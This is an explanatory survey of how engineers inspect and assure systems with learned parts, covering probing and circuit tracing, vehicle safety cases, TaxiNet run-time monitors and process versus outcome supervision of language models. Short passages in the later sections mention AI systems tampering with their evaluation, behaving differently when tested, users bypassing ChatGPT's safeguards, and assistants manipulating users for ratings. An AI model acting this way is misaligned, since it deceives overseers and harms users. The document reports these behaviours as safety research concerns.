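Belinkov and Glass (2017), in *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, probed DeepSpeech2, a network trained to turn sound into letters with only transcripts as labels. The probes used recordings in which annotators had marked every speech sound with one of 60 labels. Of the network's seven recurrent layers, the fifth gave the best results. A probe on that layer correctly identified the speech sound in 33.67% of the slices of audio, compared with 7.25% for always guessing "s".

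The information is therefore present, but this is weak evidence that the network contains a stage for recognising sounds. Probe accuracy fell again after the fifth recurrent layer and was highest in the network's lowest layers. A probe could even identify sounds fairly well from the raw input. Since no layer adds information, a higher score means only that the information has become easier for that probe to extract.

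A smaller version of the recogniser had a higher best score in its recurrent layers (37.77%) but made more word errors (15%, compared with 12%). Belinkov and Glass suggest that the upper layers of the larger network concentrate on sequences of letters. To write "bought", for example, a network has to produce a silent g. By contrast, earlier researchers had found that networks trained to recognise the sounds themselves represent sounds increasingly well towards the top layers.

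### The order of the layers

The best-known evidence for the old order comes from BERT, a language model that Google trained to fill in missing words. A traditional language-processing pipeline labels parts of speech, works out the grammar, identifies who did what to whom, and then decides which words refer to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, looked for these steps with eight tasks. For each task they trained a series of probes, each of which could read one more layer than the last. If Δ(ℓ) is the improvement when layer ℓ becomes available, the expected layer for the task is

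$$E = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,\Delta(\ell)}{\sum_\ell \Delta(\ell)}$$

The expected layers followed the order of the pipeline, with some exceptions. In a sentence about a player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the early layers represented Toronto as a city. Later layers identified it as what the player had beaten and then changed it to a sports team, a revision that a one-way pipeline could not have made.

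The expected layer is an average, so it can be misleading when the gains are spread out. In a 24-layer network, a probe might gain 20 points at the first layer and nothing afterwards on one task, which gives an expected layer of 1. On another task, it might gain the same 20 points at the first layer and half a point at each of the other 23. The expected layer is then about 5.4, although the probe gains no more at layer 5 than at the layers next to it.

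Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, found this problem in the BERT results. The largest gain came in the first layer for six of the eight tasks, and within the first four layers for all eight. The expected layer had a correlation of 0.93 with the order of the pipeline, but the evenness of the gains across layers had a correlation of 0.87 with the same order. The gains for later tasks might therefore just be more spread out across layers. A second measure in the original study, based on how much weight the probes gave each layer, had a correlation of only 0.32, which could easily be chance with eight tasks.

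Niu and colleagues ran their own probes on a smaller BERT with 12 layers, using 20 random starting points. The rank correlation between a task's best layer and its place in the pipeline was 0.50. Without surface properties such as sentence length, it fell to 0.13, so grammar and meaning were hardly distinguishable by layer. The best layer also varied from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 2.4 layers depending on the task. The researchers judged the case for a pipeline inconclusive at best.

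The order found also depends on the test sentences. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) obtained 196 different orders for seven tasks by changing how much context the examples required. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim, 2020) found a rough pipeline order in Dutch, but the information for a single task was spread over several layers.

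Some properties don't have a place in the order. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) tested 25 language models, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Simple probes could identify a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", most easily in the early layers, but they could identify its grammatical form, such as past tense, with 90% to 100% accuracy at nearly every layer.

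The order is clearer in speech models. Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, studied the self-supervised encoder wav2vec 2.0. They measured, mostly without training probes, how closely each layer's activity matched known features of the audio, the speech sounds, the words and their meanings. These features appeared in roughly that order through the layers. In a 24-layer version, the match was closest in layers 12 to 18 for word identity and in layers 14 to 16 for meaning.

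After that the order partly reversed, and the deeper layers became more like the input again, probably because the network was trained to identify hidden sound. Further training on transcripts removed the reversal in the last few layers, which then held more information about words. The researchers used these findings to change how they trained the network on transcripts, which reduced word errors when little transcribed speech was available. So knowing roughly where information lies can be useful even if the layers are not stages.

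### Information that a network does not use

A high probe score may partly reflect what the probe itself has learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed giving every word an arbitrary label, so that "dog" might always be 7 and "run" always 3. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. If a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the arbitrary labels, the first score is weak evidence that the network encodes grammar. The same 97% would be better evidence if the probe scored only 70% on the arbitrary labels. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two scores selectivity, and found that linear probes were much more selective than probes with a hidden layer, although both were about equally accurate on parts of speech.

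A selective probe still shows only that the information is present. In the two-number example, if the next layer multiplies the second number by zero, the network never uses the pitch of the voice, even though a probe can read it perfectly. An engineer can test for this by setting the second number to 0.5 for every slice and checking whether the output changes.

Elazar and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They removed all the directions in a layer's activity from which a linear probe could read a property, then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Removing part-of-speech information made BERT's predictions much worse, but removing information about phrase boundaries had almost no effect, although probes could read both. A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the network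 relied on the property. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) similarly reports that probes for syntax do not explain how well language models do on targeted tests of syntax.

### Modules that do not do their named jobs

Even when engineers divide a network into named modules before training, the modules may not learn the steps they are named for. Subramanian and colleagues (2020) tested such networks in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*. To count the black dogs in a picture, one module might find the dogs, another keep the black ones and a third count them. When the modules were trained jointly on answers alone, the network could answer correctly even though its intermediate outputs were wrong. For instance, the "find" module might fail to mark the dogs, and the later modules might compensate.

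Adding labels for some intermediate outputs and restricting what each module could compute made the modules perform the tasks they were named for much more faithfully, with little loss of accuracy.

Networks without named modules rarely divide into reusable parts either. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás and colleagues (2021) searched for the smallest set of weights that a trained network needed for each function. Different functions often used different weights, as separate modules should. But when a network had to add either of two pairs of numbers, it tended to learn addition separately for each pair, so repairing one adder would leave the other unchanged.

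### Speech models compared with their own pipelines

In the preprint *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) tested whether speech language models work like a transcriber followed by a text model. Like Papi and colleagues in their comparison with Qwen3-Omni, he matched each open speech model with a cascade that joined Whisper to the same underlying language model.

The speech model Ultravox and its matched cascade had an agreement score of 0.93 when sorting news stories into four topics, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 33% by chance. The transcript was correct in 81% of these shared errors, so the mistake came from the language model. Agreement was lower for common-sense questions (0.78) and the sentiment of film reviews (0.75), and lowest for emotion in television dialogue (0.52), where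 tone of voice matters.

Another speech model, Qwen2-Audio, behaved less like its cascade, with an agreement of 0.54 on sentiment. Yet a probe could recover about 50% of the transcript's characters from Qwen2-Audio's first layer, compared with 3% for Ultravox. How well a probe could read the transcript from the early layers therefore didn't show which model behaved more like a pipeline.

Billa also looked for the transcript inside Ultravox by applying the model's final word-prediction step to its intermediate layers. Words from the recording began to appear around layer 20, and by the last layer 34% of the recovered words were in the true transcript. For a sentence containing "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the recovered text was "the House of Commons in July".

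He then gave the recovered text to a separate copy of the same language model. On news topics, that copy agreed with Ultravox slightly more closely than the Whisper cascade did. But on sentiment it was right only 51% of the time, close to guessing, compared with 84% for Ultravox. On common sense it was right 33% of the time, compared with 67% for Ultravox. A few keywords are enough to identify a story about football, but losing the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a review. Ultravox clearly used information that this method didn't recover.

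The erasure test seems to provide the strongest evidence that Ultravox depends on an internal transcript. The table gives its accuracy after Billa removed various directions at nine layers:

| Removed | News topic | Sentiment | Common sense | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.9% | 86.1% | 70.4% | 40.8% |
| 159 directions that predict text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 159 random directions | 78.9% | 84.6% | 58.6% | 18.9% |
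| 2 directions for loudness and pitch | 70.0% | 70.4% | 50.8% | 37.7% |

Billa concludes that the text directions are causally necessary. His test shows that the model needs these directions, but not that it needs them as a transcript. A model that had lost only the transcript could still guess, and would be right about half the time on sentiment. A score of zero suggests that the model could no longer give a valid answer. Billa applied the erasure both while the model was processing the speech and while it was writing its answer, so he may have removed its ability to write.

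The emotion results are also hard to interpret. Random erasure more than halved accuracy, whereas removing loudness and pitch lowered it by only three points. A probe could still partly recover pitch from the last layer, so pitch may be another example of information the model holds but hardly uses.

The matched comparison is better evidence than the erasure, but it also has limits. Two systems can agree almost perfectly on clear recordings and still fail differently in noise, and the topic, sentiment and common-sense tests used clean synthetic voices. When Billa added background chatter as loud as the speaker, a strong cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points on these tasks, while the speech models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of them.

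### Tracing the steps behind one answer

Circuit tracing starts from a single answer and works backwards, so researchers don't have to choose a property in advance. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used it on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method has three steps:

1. Researchers train a more readable substitute for parts of the model. It consists of many features, each of which tends to be active for something recognisable, such as Texas.
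2. For one prompt, they draw a graph of which features influenced which others and the answer. The graph also includes the errors, where the substitute fails to reproduce the original model.
3. They change a feature's activity in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

The model answered Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph contained an intermediate step for Texas. When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is much better evidence that the model uses the intermediate step than a probe can give, because the later steps responded to the new value as later stages in a pipeline would.

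The same graph also had a route from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skipped "Texas". In a pipeline, the later stage would receive only the name of the state, so an engineer who found "Texas" there would know what the answer was based on. In this model, the answer depended on both routes.

The steps may also differ from those an engineer would have designed. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. The model did not use the usual method of adding the units first and carrying the one.

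Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graph covered only part of the computation. According to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, people needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. The successful cases show that intermediate steps exist, but not how often the model relies on such steps, because the easiest prompts to explain may not be typical.

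### What an engineer can inspect today

How engineers can check for rebuilt stages depends mainly on whether they have access to the model's parameters. Without access, they can compare a system's answers with those of a pipeline, but they may be unable to build the pipeline around the same language model, as Billa found with Google's Gemini. Engineers who have the parameters can train probes for any property they have labels for, test the effect of erasing that property, and trace how the model reaches individual answers. Anthropic made this tracing possible for popular open-weight models with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), but warned that the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps.

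These methods are better suited to investigating a known failure than to monitoring a reliable system. If a driving network fails to register one pedestrian in 1,000, and a probe for pedestrians misses 5% of those the network does register, the probe would flag about 51 of every 1,000 pedestrians as unregistered, and only one of those would be a real failure. The probe would have to be far more accurate to be useful as an alarm.

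Retraining a jointly trained network may move a property to other directions or layers, whereas a pipeline's interface keeps its format. Engineers therefore have to train the probe again and repeat the erasure tests, because the old results are no longer evidence about the new network.

A recovered stage is also hard to replace, unlike the recogniser in a cascade. In Ultravox, text emerges gradually across the language model's layers, which also compute the answer, so there is no separate transcriber to replace.

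## Tracing requirements and assuring systems with learned parts

Probes and circuit tracing help engineers investigate failures they have already seen, but before a car or aircraft enters service, regulators want evidence that dangerous failures will be rare enough. Engineers usually present this evidence in an assurance case (also called a safety case), a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

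### One chain from hazard to test

Much of an assurance case depends on requirement traceability, a documented link from each hazard to a requirement, to the component that meets it and to the test that shows it. A car that has to brake for pedestrians needs a chain like this:

1. Hazard: the car hits someone who is crossing the road.
2. Safety goal: at up to 50 km/h, the car stops before it reaches a pedestrian in its path.
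3. Requirement: the car detects the pedestrian early enough to stop.
4. Component: a network that finds pedestrians in camera images.
5. Test: recordings of pedestrians at known distances, followed by trials with dummies on a track.

Simple physics puts a number on "early enough". At 50 km/h a car travels 13.9 metres per second. If it starts braking 0.5 seconds after the detector's report and slows by 7 metres per second every second, its stopping distance is

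$$13.9 \times 0.5 + \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 6.9 + 13.8 \approx 21 \text{ metres}$$

The detector must therefore report the pedestrian before the car is 21 metres away. A camera running at 20 frames a second captures ten frames while the car covers the distance from 28 metres to 21, so engineers might require the detector to report the pedestrian in at least one of those ten. If another team later fits weaker brakes, they can use the documented chain to find the distance they need to recalculate.

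A requirement that uses the word "pedestrian" is hard to trace, because nobody has a formal definition that picks out every pedestrian in a camera image. The requirement doesn't settle whether a child in a cardboard costume or a woman on an electric scooter counts. In practice, the annotators' labels serve as the definition. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) lists this lack of formal specifications among the reasons neural networks are hard to analyse.

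Testing can mislead too if it scores frames one at a time, because the score doesn't show whether misses occur in a row. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of ten in a row would be 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. But frames taken a twentieth of a second apart are almost identical, so a detector that misses someone in a dark coat will probably miss them again in the next frame. If each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance of ten in a row is 0.01 × 0.9⁹, or about 1 in 260. The detector would score 99% in both cases.

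A network that turns images directly into steering and braking has no detector, so engineers trace the safety goal directly to the whole network and to tests of the whole car. A jointly trained network such as UniAD has a detection output that engineers can test, but a good detection score supports the safety goal only if the car's braking depends on that output.

### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers harm from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed sensor or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could control it. The rating determines how strict development and testing must be. The standard requires engineers to trace safety goals through to tests. In ordinary software they can link a requirement to particular lines of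 code, but in a neural network they can link it only to the whole network, not to particular weights.

A network that overlooks a pedestrian without any fault in its software or hardware has not malfunctioned in this sense. ISO 21448 covers such harm, where everything works as built but the design is not good enough. Engineers following it look for conditions that trigger failures, such as low sun, and try to reduce the risk from dangerous situations they haven't yet discovered. The analysis concerns the whole car's behaviour, so engineers can apply it to a single network, but they have fewer clues to why low sun caused a failure than they would with a modular pipeline.

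ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles, including requirements on training data and monitoring after release. If a network has no internal interfaces, engineers can attach requirements only to its data, inputs and outputs. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists the topics the case must cover. It does not prescribe a design or a passing score, so a company may use a single network if it can make the safety case for it.

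EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, asks for "learning assurance", which includes evidence that the data cover the intended operating conditions and that the network performs well on new data. Its 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not the most autonomous ones. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, provides argument patterns for each step from requirements to deployment. It starts from safety requirements that engineers have already assigned to the learned component. In a pipeline, one such requirement could be the rule about reporting pedestrians between 28 and 21 metres. A single end-to-end network is almost the whole system, so its requirement is not much more specific than "drive safely".

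### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless cars. The rules centre on a safety case and a safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that automated driving must be at least as good as a competent human driver's. Manufacturers must show that their virtual testing tools are credible and keep monitoring their cars after release. Siddartha Khastgir called the approach "technology neutral" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), which suggests that the rules favour neither pipelines nor single networks.

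The forum added identical rules to two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, manufacturers can sell a car made in one member country in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China are not members of that agreement and voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. A UN official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, but WAM reported that this would happen about a month after adoption. January seems more likely, because new regulations under the 1958 agreement normally take about six months to enter into force. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

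### Proving safety one part at a time

A pipeline lets engineers build a safety argument from separate proofs. If part A guarantees P, and part B guarantees Q whenever P holds, then the two together guarantee Q. This is called assume-guarantee reasoning:

$$\frac{\langle \text{true} \rangle\, A\, \langle P \rangle \qquad \langle P \rangle\, B\, \langle Q \rangle}{\langle \text{true} \rangle\, A \parallel B\, \langle Q \rangle}$$

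The premises are above the line and the conclusion is below it. "True" means no assumption is needed. In the braking example, A is the detector and P is the claim that it reports every pedestrian in time. B is the braking system, and Q is the claim that the car stops in time. The second premise follows from the stopping-distance formula if the brakes perform as stated. Nobody can prove the first premise, so the conclusion remains conditional on it.

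Păsăreanu and colleagues found a way to use this reasoning without proving anything about the network. They studied an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. A controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

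The researchers left out the camera and the network and asked which network outputs would keep the aircraft safe. In the simplest version, they divided position into left, centre and right, and heading into left, straight and right. Their model of the controller and aircraft had 99 states. An algorithm marks the unsafe states, works backwards to find the outputs that could lead to them, and forbids those outputs. The result, which has seven states, is the weakest assumption that guarantees safety, so it forbids no output unnecessarily. With 303 possible outputs instead of nine, the model had 92,709 states, the assumption had 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds.

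The assumption allows harmless mistakes. When the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, the network may report that the aircraft is in the centre or that it is pointing straight, but not both. Each permitted answer makes the controller turn left. Boeing's engineers were using such rules to help write requirements for the network.

A second version of the assumption serves as a run-time monitor, which aborts the operation if the network's outputs don't match a permitted sequence. With the monitor, the modelled aircraft never leaves the taxiway or turns too far, whatever the network outputs. This is a strong guarantee for a network that nobody has analysed, but it depends on having a safe way to abort and an accurate model of the aircraft.

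The monitor receives the network's estimates but not the aircraft's true position. It can still calculate the position because each command in the model moves the aircraft by a fixed amount from a known start. On a real taxiway, wind or a wet surface could push the aircraft away from its calculated position, and the monitor might then allow an unsafe turn. The monitor also makes an abort almost certain if the aircraft taxis long enough, although a more accurate network delays the abort.

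### Learned perception in changing conditions

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), a companion study, calculated the probability of failure instead of trying to rule it out. The researchers ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images and counted its mistakes. The network reported the aircraft's heading correctly in 95.7% of images when the aircraft pointed left, but in only 51.6% when it pointed right. The researchers put these rates into a model of the whole system to calculate the chance that the aircraft would leave the taxiway. A check on the network's internal activity rejected about 18% of the images and raised heading accuracy from 70% to 76% for the rest.

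The calculation assumes that the images are representative and that conditions never change. The model also draws each error independently, with probabilities that depend only on the aircraft's current state. But bad light that causes one error will probably cause the next, which is also the problem with the calculation for ten missed frames.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) report in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that TaxiNet estimated heading correctly for 91.25% of images taken in bright light but only 53.87% of those taken in the dark. They built a separate model for each lighting condition and a method that bounds the risk for any order of bright and dark periods, but an expert has to list the conditions in advance. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) argues that such methods often lack guarantees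 that account for the limited number of images.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, estimate whether a guarantee still applies in a new environment. They give each error rate a range and calculate the highest chance of failure within those ranges. They then use data from the new environment to estimate how likely its error rates are to fall within the ranges. The result combines a safety level with a confidence level, such as 95% confidence that at least 99% of runs will be safe. In tests on two simple simulated tasks, the method reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones.

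Engineers still lack some of the tools for such arguments. Pinto, Corso and Schmerling (2023), in *Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System*, list several, including probabilistic contracts for parts that sometimes fail and ways to combine specifications written in different languages.

### Evidence for a single network

Engineers can test a complete car on the road without looking inside its network. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles this would take. If a fleet has r deaths per mile on average, its chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−rn). Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below r therefore takes

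$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

miles without a death. For the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, and so 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

Waymo's record shows that a large company can now drive 275 million miles. But a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and strictly speaking, the count should restart after any software change that might affect safety. The calculation also assumes that the roads stay the same. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that people who get used to driverless cars may drive more aggressively around them.

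Closed-loop simulation lets engineers repeat events that are rare on the road. Suppose a child runs in front of the car once every million miles, and the car hits the child in one of every 10,000 simulated cases. The estimated rate is then one such collision per 10 billion miles. Its accuracy depends on the once-per-million-miles figure and on how closely the simulated children, cameras and brakes resemble real ones. The estimate also leaves out dangers nobody thought to simulate.

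A run-time checker can veto a network's actions without any knowledge of how the network chose them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), from Mobileye, proposed rules that such a checker could enforce in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They called the rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). One rule sets the smallest safe gap behind another car:

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

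Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes at b_max at most. If both cars travel at 50 km/h, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and a, b_min and b_max are 2, 5 and 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 17 metres.

RSS has further rules for cutting in, right of way and limited visibility. They are meant to keep the car from causing a crash, since it cannot avoid every crash that others cause. The proof for the gap assumes correct measurements and a front car that brakes no harder than b_max. If the front car hits a wall and stops instantly, the rear car needs 29 metres to stop.

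Such a checker, like Waymo's onboard layer, is only as independent as its information about other road users. A company that adds one to a single network therefore needs a separate source of this information, which brings back part of the modular pipeline. Guan and colleagues still list run-time safety assurance as an open problem in end-to-end driving.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want mathematical guarantees for AI systems in general, including ones more capable than people. Their proposal has three components:

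- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For the braking car, the world model would include the physics of braking and how pedestrians might move. The guarantee covers the AI and the hardware and software around it, so it does not depend on readable stages inside the network.

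The proposal responds to the limits of testing. People tested ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got round its safeguards within a day. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but engineers reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade once they had better theory.

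One difficulty is writing the specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is hard to define formally, and suggest defining it separately for each use or working with several specifications at once. Even a precise specification can fail to capture what people want from the system, since a car that never moves satisfies "never drive into a pedestrian".

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that a proof applies only to a model of the world, and that nobody has accurate enough models for the most worrying threats, such as those involving biology. The proposal's definition requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. Engineers may come close to this for an aircraft on a taxiway, but it is much harder for a general assistant used by millions of people.

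### When every part meets its requirement

Suppose a car's detector reports a pedestrian at 28 metres, its controller starts braking within 0.5 seconds, and its brakes achieve 7 m/s² on a dry track. Every part meets its requirement, but on a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 31 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian. Testing the parts separately would not reveal the problem if the requirements did not cover wet roads.

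A failure can also arise at an interface. Suppose the controller avoids false alarms by braking only after three reports in a row. The detector can meet its requirement by reporting once in ten frames, but the car will then not brake. Assume-guarantee reasoning reveals this mismatch before any road test, because the detector guarantees less than the controller assumes. It would not automatically reveal the wet-road problem, but it requires engineers to write down the braking rate they assumed, so a reviewer can question it.

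Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* that fixed interfaces let engineers assure each part separately and update it without assuring the whole system again, provided the part meets its specification. They expect this approach to reach its limits as parts depend more on one another. For example, the car's plan depends on what other drivers are likely to do, which in turn depends on the car's plan. This circular dependence can lead to bad driving even when every value that crosses an interface is acceptable.

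They also compare two roads where perception finds similar free space. One is a motorway with a queue in the right-hand lane. The other passes a school at the end of the day, where children may step out between parked vehicles. A perception stage that reports the free space correctly meets its requirement on both roads, but a car that drives through all of that space at the speed limit could hit a child outside the school.

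Modularity helps most with parts that engineers can model accurately, such as controllers and brakes. It reduces the unproved part of the safety argument to a few claims about perception, and engineers can identify which of those claims may no longer hold with a new camera or on a darker road. The claims still need statistical evidence, as the behaviour of a single end-to-end network does. Modularity helps less with the rarest failures, because many of them are likely to come from situations that the requirements don't cover.

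## Language models: judging the steps or only the answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question, and people can check it for mistakes. Developers can base the model's reward on each step (process supervision) or only on the final answer (outcome supervision). Process supervision resembles labelling what each stage of a pipeline passes on, while outcome supervision resembles the strict form of end-to-end learning. Ordinary gradients cannot pass through written words, just as they cannot pass through a transcript, so developers use reinforcement learning. The model writes many solutions, and training makes the words in the rewarded ones more likely.

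### Two safety proposals

*Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) argues for judging a system's steps, for two reasons. First, the outcome of a long research project or a government policy may take decades to appear, but people can judge the short tasks that make it up. Second, if training rewards high evaluations, a very capable system may eventually find it easier to corrupt the evaluation, for instance by tampering with a sensor, than to do the job. A system whose components are each checked on their own role has less to gain from this. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) cites the essay for the claim that directly rewarding sound reasoning is safer than treating good outcomes as a sign of it.

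Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that engineers can almost always improve any single measure by training the whole system on it, and that the components then lose their separate meanings. They expected strong pressure to train systems this way. Critics add that a process with thousands of hand-written parts may be harder to predict than a network trained for one known outcome, so people might do better to focus their limited attention on specifying that outcome.

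Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed limiting tasks instead of supervising steps. He expected advanced AI to consist of many services. Sotala (2020) quotes a definition of a service as a system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. Translating a book takes broad knowledge of the world, but a translation service does not need extra money or power once it has finished the book.

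Drexler accepted end-to-end training within a service but doubted that it was the best way to build one system for everything. For example, a network trained only on roads may see too few children chasing balls to predict what they will do, whereas a separate model of human behaviour could learn this from playgrounds. He warned that if such training did scale, engineers might be unable to identify, separate and test a system's components.

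Language models have weakened part of this argument, because a single network now translates, writes programs and holds conversations. The argument for bounded tasks still holds, since engineers can give a general model a narrow job and limited access, but they don't have to. Drexler's example of the danger was a system with internet access and a goal that some people will want to give it, moving as much money as possible into chosen accounts. Such a system might profit by manipulating news or crashing a power grid.

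### Right answers with wrong steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) made the first comprehensive comparison, on a natural-language task, between supervising a model's steps and supervising only its final answer. They used grade-school math problems and counted both wrong final answers and right answers with at least one wrong step in the reasoning. In one problem, the model had to work out how many masks someone uses in two days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the correct answer, 12.

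One version of the model learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. Another started from five worked examples and then learned from whichever of its own attempts reached the right answer. Each version generated 96 solutions per problem. The researchers chose among them by taking the most common answer or using a reward model, a second network that scores solutions. They trained one reward model on whether final answers were right and another on 9,856 human labels for individual steps.

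| Model learned from | Solution chosen by | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

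Models trained on final answers got almost as many answers right, although each label was only a few characters long instead of a whole solution, but the reasoning behind those answers was worse. The step figures are noisy because they come from 200 solutions per model and the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both raters had to find an error and 31.7% if one was enough.

The reward model trained only on answers also learned to judge steps. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a wrong step is easier for the network than working out the answer. When they used this model's scores as the reward instead of the final answer, wrong steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually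 leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks bad behaviour can improve the outcome, as when an assistant manipulates its users into giving it higher ratings.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder, competition-style problems and collected far more labels, about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. Their reward model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps at 0.98 give a score of 0.82, but lowering one of them to 0.3 reduces the score to 0.25. Picking the solution with the best score solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, the model trained on steps picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained only on answers and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

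The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical data, using the large reward model in place of human labellers. Training on steps still gave clearly better results. Their explanation is that most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so labelling an attempt "wrong" provides little information unless the label also shows where the error is. They think Uesato and colleagues saw similar results from both methods because that study had few step labels.

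Lightman and colleagues called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. They did not use these rewards to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their result shows that step labels help to choose among finished solutions, but not whether rewarding steps during training makes a model reason better.

### DeepSeek-R1 and outcome rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek took the opposite course in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained a first model, R1-Zero, with rewards only for a correct final answer and for marking off the reasoning from the answer. For each question the model wrote 16 solutions. If solution i earned a reward r_i, its training signal was

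$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four of the 16 solutions are right and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The signal is then about +1.7 for each right solution and −0.6 for each wrong one. It applies to every word of a solution, so training also reinforces any wrong steps that came before a right answer. If all 16 fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a capable starting model, and DeepSeek's first attempts with smaller ones failed.

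R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without any examples of how to do so. DeepSeek had avoided examples because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

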